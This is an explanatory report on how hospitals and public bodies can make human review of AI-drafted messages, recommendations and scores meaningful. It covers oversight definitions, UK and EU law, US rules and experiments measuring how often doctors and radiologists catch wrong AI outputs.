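# Designing Human Review of AI Outputs in Busy Public Services and Clinics

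## What is meaningful human oversight of AI outputs?

Human oversight of AI means that assigned people watch an AI system's outputs and can intervene to prevent or correct harm. Hospitals, benefit offices and other public bodies depend on it wherever software drafts a letter, reads a scan, scores a case or recommends a decision and a staff member must answer for the result. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the output. Few reviewers do this full-time, and they often have only seconds or minutes per case.

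A primary care doctor with a short gap between appointments may open an inbox full of patient messages, each with a reply already drafted by an AI system. The doctor can send the draft as it stands, edit it, or delete it and start again. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, announced a pilot of such drafts in April 2023, and many US health systems have adopted them since, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a Dartmouth news report on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote in about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply about how the medication might require some adjustment in diet, and a doctor replaced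 it with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

In Nevada, people who dispute a decision on their unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and rules on the case. The state worked with Google on a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the tool takes about two minutes, and the referee may then spend another three to five minutes checking the findings and the law cited before issuing the final decision. The same work used to take hours. The tool is used only for appeals, not first claims, but the referee is in the same position as any caseworker who opens a file that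 already contains a recommendation.

A governance committee, rather than the doctor or the referee, periodically decides whether and how an AI system remains in use. It may meet four times a year. It will probably never hear about the woman with nausea, because it sees totals, complaints and whatever else people think to bring to it.

### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. A hospital that just hopes its doctors will notice bad drafts has no oversight in this sense, because it hasn't assigned or trained anyone to check them. By this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a count of approvals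 can't show.

Official documents often ask for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the two words as synonyms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, separates them slightly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls involvement meaningful if it improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The difference matters little outside legal tests, and both words exclude a signature that changes nothing.

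### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no output takes effect without their approval. A person is on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can stop or redirect it. The two can look very similar on a screen. An older scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels: on one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

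The doctor and the referee are both in the loop. If the clinic sent each draft after ten minutes unless a nurse stopped it, the nurse would be on the loop.

Baum and Laux argue that being in the loop is not oversight. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and can click without judging anything. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They allow one person to hold both roles. Otherwise the definition would exclude the doctor, which seems too strict for a clinic where nobody else will read the message before the patient does. As an example of someone doing both, Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides some of its outputs and reports the pattern of errors. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the AI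 proposed.

An approval is not evidence that anyone checked the output, and a person who runs a process all day is badly placed to assess it independently. Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher level and showing reviewers where their judgement differs from an outside benchmark.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff may well be in the loop for the outcome of each review, but that doesn't establish whether anyone is in the loop for the selection. Being selected can be stressful for a claimant even if the review finds nothing wrong.

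### Before the output takes effect, or after

A check before an AI output takes effect can protect the patient it concerns. A check afterwards can sometimes repair the damage, for instance by reversing a wrong refusal of benefit, but it mostly helps people whose cases come later. Baum and Laux call these synchronous and asynchronous oversight. The difference is whether the output has already taken effect, not how much time has passed, so an office that holds a week's decisions until a Friday check is reviewing beforehand, while an auditor who reads a letter one minute after it was sent is reviewing afterwards.

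Later review can reveal patterns that a doctor checking a single draft cannot see. The doctor might see one draft that failed to ask about pregnancy, but someone who reads several hundred can see that the drafts often fail to ask follow-up questions, as the Dartmouth researchers found. Gaube and colleagues therefore place real-time oversight of single outputs beneath a "systemic" layer for monitoring the system's aggregate behaviour and a compliance layer for enforcing rules and contracts. The governance committee mostly works on past cases, but its decisions set limits on future ones. In their radiology example, a committee restricts the AI tool to certain patient groups.

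People who review AI outputs afterwards can easily forget why they are doing it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they read logs of an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students and gave feedback on at least five a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections mattered, and a redesigned interface did not resolve that uncertainty. The sample was small and came from one course, and the lecturer had withheld the tutors' feedback from the system for most of the term, which gave them reason to doubt that it mattered. Still, a committee that never tells frontline staff what became of their reports puts them in the same position.

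### Four conditions

A reviewer in the right position must also be able to act. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. In September 2025, the EDPS adopted these conditions in plainer terms, as means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency to override, and fitting intentions.

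The nausea message shows what each does. The AI's draft left out a question but contained nothing glaringly false, and a doctor can correct that omission only if several things are in place.

The doctor cannot intervene if the portal sends the draft before the doctor opens the inbox, or if the "reject" button has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option.

Suppose the button works, but the screen shows only the draft and the patient's last sentence, not her age or medication. The draft's diet advice would look sensible. The doctor could read it five times and miss the mistake, because the evidence against it isn't on the screen.

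A doctor without agency suspects that a patient is pregnant but sends the AI's draft anyway. Perhaps the clinic requires doctors to justify every change to the AI's text in writing, and the last colleague who kept making changes was reprimanded.

A reviewer can have the wrong intentions even when the other conditions for oversight are met. If a doctor is judged by how many messages they clear per hour, their goal becomes clearing messages, and accepting the AI's draft is the quickest way to do that.

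The two lists differ on the third condition. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and they give boredom, lack of sleep and illness as examples of what undermines it. The EDPS writes about authority, and about staff who fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right. In both cases the draft goes out, but the remedies are different, because rest breaks don't help a caseworker whose manager forbids overrides.

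Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare recipients' declared income. Many employees processed debt notices without proper review while management set volume targets. The EDPS classes this as a problem of intentions. That seems a little hard on the staff, because targets that leave no time to review notices also deprive them of agency and information.

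Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from philosophical analysis and use the psychology of automation to identify what helps or hinders each one. They deliberately don't specify how much information is enough in a setting such as a hospital, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. On their account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, so an employer that withholds any of those three cannot fairly hold the reviewer responsible for an error that got through.

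### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can fail in two directions, and a plain table keeps them apart.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override |
| **AI output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct override |

A false acceptance is a wrong output that the reviewer lets through. A mistaken override is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or changes for the worse. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they detect. Real outputs don't always fit neatly into these categories. For example, a doctor who makes a draft message warmer but leaves a wrong dose in it has edited the message and still made a false acceptance.

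Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, makes false acceptance more likely. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because people's attention is then better spent elsewhere, and that a long run without trouble can turn it into what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, is consistent with this. Respondents reported checking an average of 70% of AI-generated clinical documents line by line, and 64% said they had met a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the output more checked it less completely. These habits are self-reported, and the survey can't show whether the trust came first.

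People mistakenly override AI outputs because they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. Sterz and colleagues also mention people who overwrite outputs to feel needed.

It is tempting to watch only the catch rate, and some invented numbers show why that misleads. Say an office handles 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 and put them right, a catch rate of 60%, and 20 get through. If the same reviewers also spoil 40 of the 950 correct recommendations, the office ends up with 60 wrong decisions, ten more than if nobody had looked. Review reduces the number of errors only when

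share of outputs wrong × catch rate > share of outputs right × rate of mistaken override.

If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, review introduces more errors than it removes once reviewers spoil more than about 3.2% of the correct outputs. If 1% are wrong, the limit is about 0.6%. These figures treat all errors as equally bad, but a missed pregnancy can matter more than many clumsy sentences. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Someone who acts on weaker evidence will accept fewer wrong outputs but override more correct ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the reviewer needs better cues or more skill in reading them. Actual catch rates have to be measured in experiments and field studies.

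How often staff use the AI's output is an even weaker measure of oversight. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of the messages got no response from anyone, so the low rate is not good evidence of vigilance.

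### Bainbridge's irony

The narrowing margin in that arithmetic is a version of a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. The EDPS quotes the paper's central point, which is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge, from some distance, whether its decisions look acceptable.

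Nevada's referees are close to this position. Going back through the whole transcript uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. In three minutes, a referee can confirm that the cited law exists and that the ruling reads sensibly, which is roughly Bainbridge's judgement from a distance. An agency spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, which sounds more like real checking. But officials said the tool itself takes five minutes and an unaided ruling takes anything from ten minutes to several hours, so on the simplest appeals, using the tool and checking its output carefully takes longer than working without it. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, expected referees to become less careful over time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

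The irony is weaker when the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the system lacks. Bainbridge was writing about systems that outperform their operators at a defined task, and an AI that drafts messages to patients often isn't such a system. The doctor who asked about pregnancy used clinical experience to add a question missing from the draft, which took a few seconds and required no recomputation. A referee who held the hearing has some of the same advantage, but a caseworker looking at a risk score built from hundreds of data fields has almost none, so a few seconds of review achieve very little.

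## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

In the UK, a caseworker's glance at a risk score can affect which rights the claimant has afterwards, even if it has no effect on the decision. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament added Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the safeguards in Article 22C have applied since 5 February 2026.

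### What turns on "meaningful"

Suppose a council refuses someone housing support on the advice of an AI system. If nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22C entitles the applicant to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, none of those safeguards applies if a caseworker was meaningfully involved, even where the AI materially influenced the outcome. The applicant may still have an ordinary right of appeal. The council has an incentive to call its review meaningful, because it then avoids these duties, and the applicant can't easily find out whether the caseworker read anything.

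*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, distinguishes two roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and organisations also carry it out to comply with data protection law. For example, the part played by the caseworker who signs a refusal affects whether the decision counts as solely automated, while a colleague's review after a complaint serves as the safeguard. An office can therefore have enough staff to review complaints but no useful human review before decisions are sent.

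The rules are stricter for clinics and disability benefits because health data has special legal protection. Article 22B forbids significant, solely automated decisions based even partly on such data, with narrow exceptions. These decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents. They are also allowed if a contract makes them necessary or the law requires or authorises them, but only if they also meet a substantial public interest condition. If a hospital's human review is only nominal, its decisions may therefore count as solely automated and be unlawful.

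These requirements apply only to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a benefit qualifies, but drafting a reply about diet probably doesn't, so Article 22A gives little protection to the patient with nausea, who depends on her doctor's professional duties instead. The Department for Work and Pensions' selection of Universal Credit claims for review is harder to classify, because a review that delayed someone's payments would start to look significant even though the claim hadn't been refused.

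The EU's GDPR, from which the British version descends, is stricter. The British regulator describes the UK's change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The EU has kept the prohibition. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about its drivers. The conduct included deactivating accounts without adequately informing the drivers, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews.

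### The Information Commissioner's tests

The UK GDPR barely defines "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and Article 22D lets the Secretary of State specify by regulations which cases do or don't count. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the fullest interpretation so far. It is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, which updated it on 31 March 2026.

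A human reviewer has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Their assessment should have a real effect on the outcome, and they should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and they should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. A person who only enters the data or who designed the system does not count as a reviewer.

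The ICO's tests largely overlap with the four conditions for effective oversight, but they have no clear equivalent of fitting intentions, so they don't address hourly quotas.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. The same reasoning applies to routing, which means sending some outputs to closer review than others according to estimated risk. If an office sends its riskiest tenth of cases to a caseworker and lets the rest through untouched, the decisions in the other nine-tenths are solely automated. That may be lawful and a sensible use of staff time, but the office must then give the people affected the Article 22C safeguards wherever the decision is significant.

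The draft's examples are less demanding than its list. In one, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. The example does not specify how long the manager spent reviewing the data, or whether the manager had ever declined to issue a warning after a flag.

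The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the responses will inform the final guidance, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so organisations are working from a draft.

They also seem to apply the idea unevenly. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently. After speaking with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, it concluded that many employers who automate hiring are probably making solely automated decisions. According to an article on the legal site Chambers, they don't realise they are doing so. This was a small group, and recruitment differs from benefits work, but a manager who believes that a person is deciding has no reason to offer the safeguards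 for solely automated decisions.

### What Parliament's committee wants

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It concluded that the existing law is "patchy and confused". It also took the view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). A person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

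This test is harder to meet than the ICO's. Even a fully trained referee who is free to depart from the AI's recommendation would struggle to show that it hadn't shaped their view if they read it before the evidence. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, an independent regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that organisations deploying systems with significant effects on people would have to state when they are using AI and explain what for. The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that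 deploy their systems. A council that takes on this liability is responsible for faults it is badly placed to find, and may rely on its caseworkers to find them.

None of this is law. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments by the mid-November deadline, according to an update to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group and other organisations have since written to the Prime Minister to complain.

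### An older duty to ask questions

Public bodies in Britain have another obligation that doesn't depend on the word "meaningful". It comes from a 1970s dispute about grammar schools in Tameside, where a newly elected council decided to keep selective schools that its predecessor had agreed to replace. The council had little time to choose pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with its predecessor's scheme.

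In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so in Lord Diplock's view he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that this duty extends to officials who act on AI advice. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

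The main difficulty is that courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. A decision isn't unlawful merely because further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because the information needed for a rational decision depends on the circumstances, and the system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies on it substantially.

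Huq's reading seems right in principle for a score that largely determines the outcome, but it may achieve less in practice than Craig's. A council with the supplier's test results on file could argue that it had inquired, even if nobody had tested the system on local claimants.

The Tameside duty is also hard to meet during frontline review. A caseworker with three minutes can't investigate how a supplier trained its model. Someone else in the authority has to do that before the system goes live and tell the caseworker what they found.

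A public body with discretion must also not "fetter" it, which means limiting its own choices in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a decision-maker who can choose among several outcomes but adopts a yes/no process after an algorithm's recommendation, which excludes the other lawful outcomes. On this view, a screen offering only "accept" and "reject" could be a legal problem as well as a design problem, even if the reviewer often presses "reject".

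### The EU AI Act, clause by clause

EU law sets out what a reviewer needs in more detail than UK law does. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and healthcare services, systems for triaging emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A tool that only drafts replies to patients may not fall into any of these groups.

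Article 14 mostly binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of these measures into the product, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, puts the others in place.

Paragraph 4 sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A benefits caseworker would need to know, for example, that a score is unreliable for people with irregular earnings. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of an error in the claim, or only that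 the claim ranks above 80% of others, and a caseworker who confuses the two will misjudge many claims.

Point (b) is stranger because it concerns a state of mind. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias. A provider can print a warning or pay for training, but these may not keep the overseer aware, and a person can know about a bias and still have it.

Point (d) requires that the overseer be able, in any particular situation, to decide against using the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) requires that they be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Crick cautions that an override gives little assurance if staff don't understand it, if their organisation discourages it, or if there isn't time to use it.

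Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On a plain reading, the Polish job centre managers who prohibited overrides would have breached this rule had it existed and covered their system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when one of the listed high-risk systems helps to make a decision about them.

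Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures. A hospital can therefore decide how many reviewers to employ and how many cases to give each one, provided the reviewers have the "necessary support", which the Act doesn't quantify.

Neither article binds anyone yet. The duties for benefit systems and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were running late.

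| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefit eligibility and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities and already on the market or in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An older system comes under the rules sooner if its design changes significantly after the relevant date in the first two rows. If a benefits agency installs a scoring tool in 2027 and makes no such change, it could run the tool for about three years before Article 26 requires it to give reviewers authority or support.

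The same regulation softened the training duty in Article 4, which already applied. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers whether software allows for human review. Under a 2016 federal law, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

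In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA says that for clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, the developer should describe the software's intended use, its inputs, its underlying logic and the data behind it in language they can follow. The software should also flag relevant gaps, such as missing patient information. Software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't meet this standard, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

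Of these rules, this one comes closest to making time a condition of review. But the FDA is deciding whether to regulate a product. A tool can avoid regulation because a clinician could check its reasoning, and then be used in a clinic where nobody has time to.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that judgement. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically.

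A signature alone wouldn't satisfy the California law. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in bulk after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can consider a medical history in that time, so a doctor working at that pace would presumably break the law. It would be much harder to judge whether a doctor who spent 40 seconds on each claim had complied.

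### What the rules leave undefined

None of these provisions sets a minimum number of minutes per case. This is defensible, since a referee with a long transcript needs more time than a doctor with a two-line message, and any fixed number would be wrong for one of them. But an office that allows 40 seconds per case and one that allows 15 minutes can both declare that they have trained staff with authority to override.

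Article 14 of the AI Act sets a precise review requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't require an equivalent figure for the people who check the system. A hospital could therefore know the error rate of its triage software without knowing what share of those errors its nurses catch.

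Officials can still fill these gaps. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, the ICO has to finish its guidance, and British ministers can use Article 22D. But more detailed rules would help only if reviewers could meet them. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often rely on people to perform oversight that, on the evidence, they can't perform reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

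The ICO's draft calls for a record of how a person was involved in each decision. Entries marked "reviewed and approved" would partly meet that, but they wouldn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong recommendation. None of the provisions described here requires an organisation to check this.

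## How often do reviewers catch wrong AI outputs?

An organisation can measure a catch rate only if somebody already knows which outputs are wrong. Researchers usually plant errors in an experiment, but occasionally they can study errors caused by a technical fault. In three experiments, doctors got between a fifth and three-fifths of cases right when the AI was wrong. Call screeners at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania handled a faulty risk score better than those figures would suggest.

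### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to listen to recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each recording came with brief patient information, two pictures of the sound and an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control the errors, and told all participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

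The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the pictures and sound also came from different recordings, as a deliberate extra clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

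In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake and rejected correct recommendations. Only one recommendation in ten was wrong, so a score of 81% means that they rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the correct ones.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that it had become worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, or neutral, on a five-point scale, even though the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

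Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help. In the last block this group scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

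The group that judged first could still hear a murmur. Their initial, unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, even with the mismatched pictures. But their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did, and many gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question themselves before they questioned the system.

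Every participant met the blocks in the same order, and no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so the researchers can't rule out order effects. The last block changed both the AI's accuracy and the match between sound and picture at once. Real malfunctions may also come and go, or affect only some patients. A doctor in a clinic would have a patient to examine and a record to read, which should make errors easier to catch, but participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, reliance on the AI rose under time pressure.

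### Mammograms and experience

Radiologists had already shown much the same weakness in 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

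| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives a minimum catch rate. The true rate may be higher, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion but choose another wrong one. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, but this group had only five people.

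In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but says it does not show how often this happens in routine screening. The AI was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

Radiologists can also be wrong when they disagree with AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study that also used mammograms, radiologists were wrong in 70% of the decisions where they departed from the AI's suggestion. Counting every disagreement as a catch would therefore have greatly overstated how often they caught wrong outputs.

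Experience helped more in some other studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI outputs nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, while accuracy held steady among advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but their participants came from many specialties, with only about a tenth from cardiology. Practice at the particular judgement the AI is making may protect reviewers, with general seniority adding little.

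### Four bad drafts in eighteen

The experiment closest to an ordinary clinic inbox is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

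In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which were wrong. On average, they caught about one-third of the wrong drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft but left the error in. An audit that treated any edit as careful review would have counted these cases as successes.

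Correcting a draft takes more work than accepting it with a click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. The Dartmouth researchers found that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than they would have spent writing one. If so, a doctor who is short of time will find it quicker to send the draft unedited or ignore it than to correct it.

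In real clinics, staff mostly ignore AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several trials in live record systems where clinicians used roughly 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, clinicians used only 2.6% with little or no editing. A doctor who discards most drafts will send fewer wrong ones than the simulation suggests.

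Some evidence also suggests that clinicians choose sensibly which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI-based checker to count errors in real drafts. The drafts that clinicians used had 60% fewer errors, 0.27 per draft instead of 0.69. The simulated inbox had no such filter, because the researchers asked the doctors to work through all 18 messages.

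### Doctors who could see the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors discover that an AI is wrong when they learn what happened to each patient. The study used a made-up disease and drug. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 fictitious patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were not. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether that patient recovered.

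The AI's labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the best policy was to treat everybody. On average, physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

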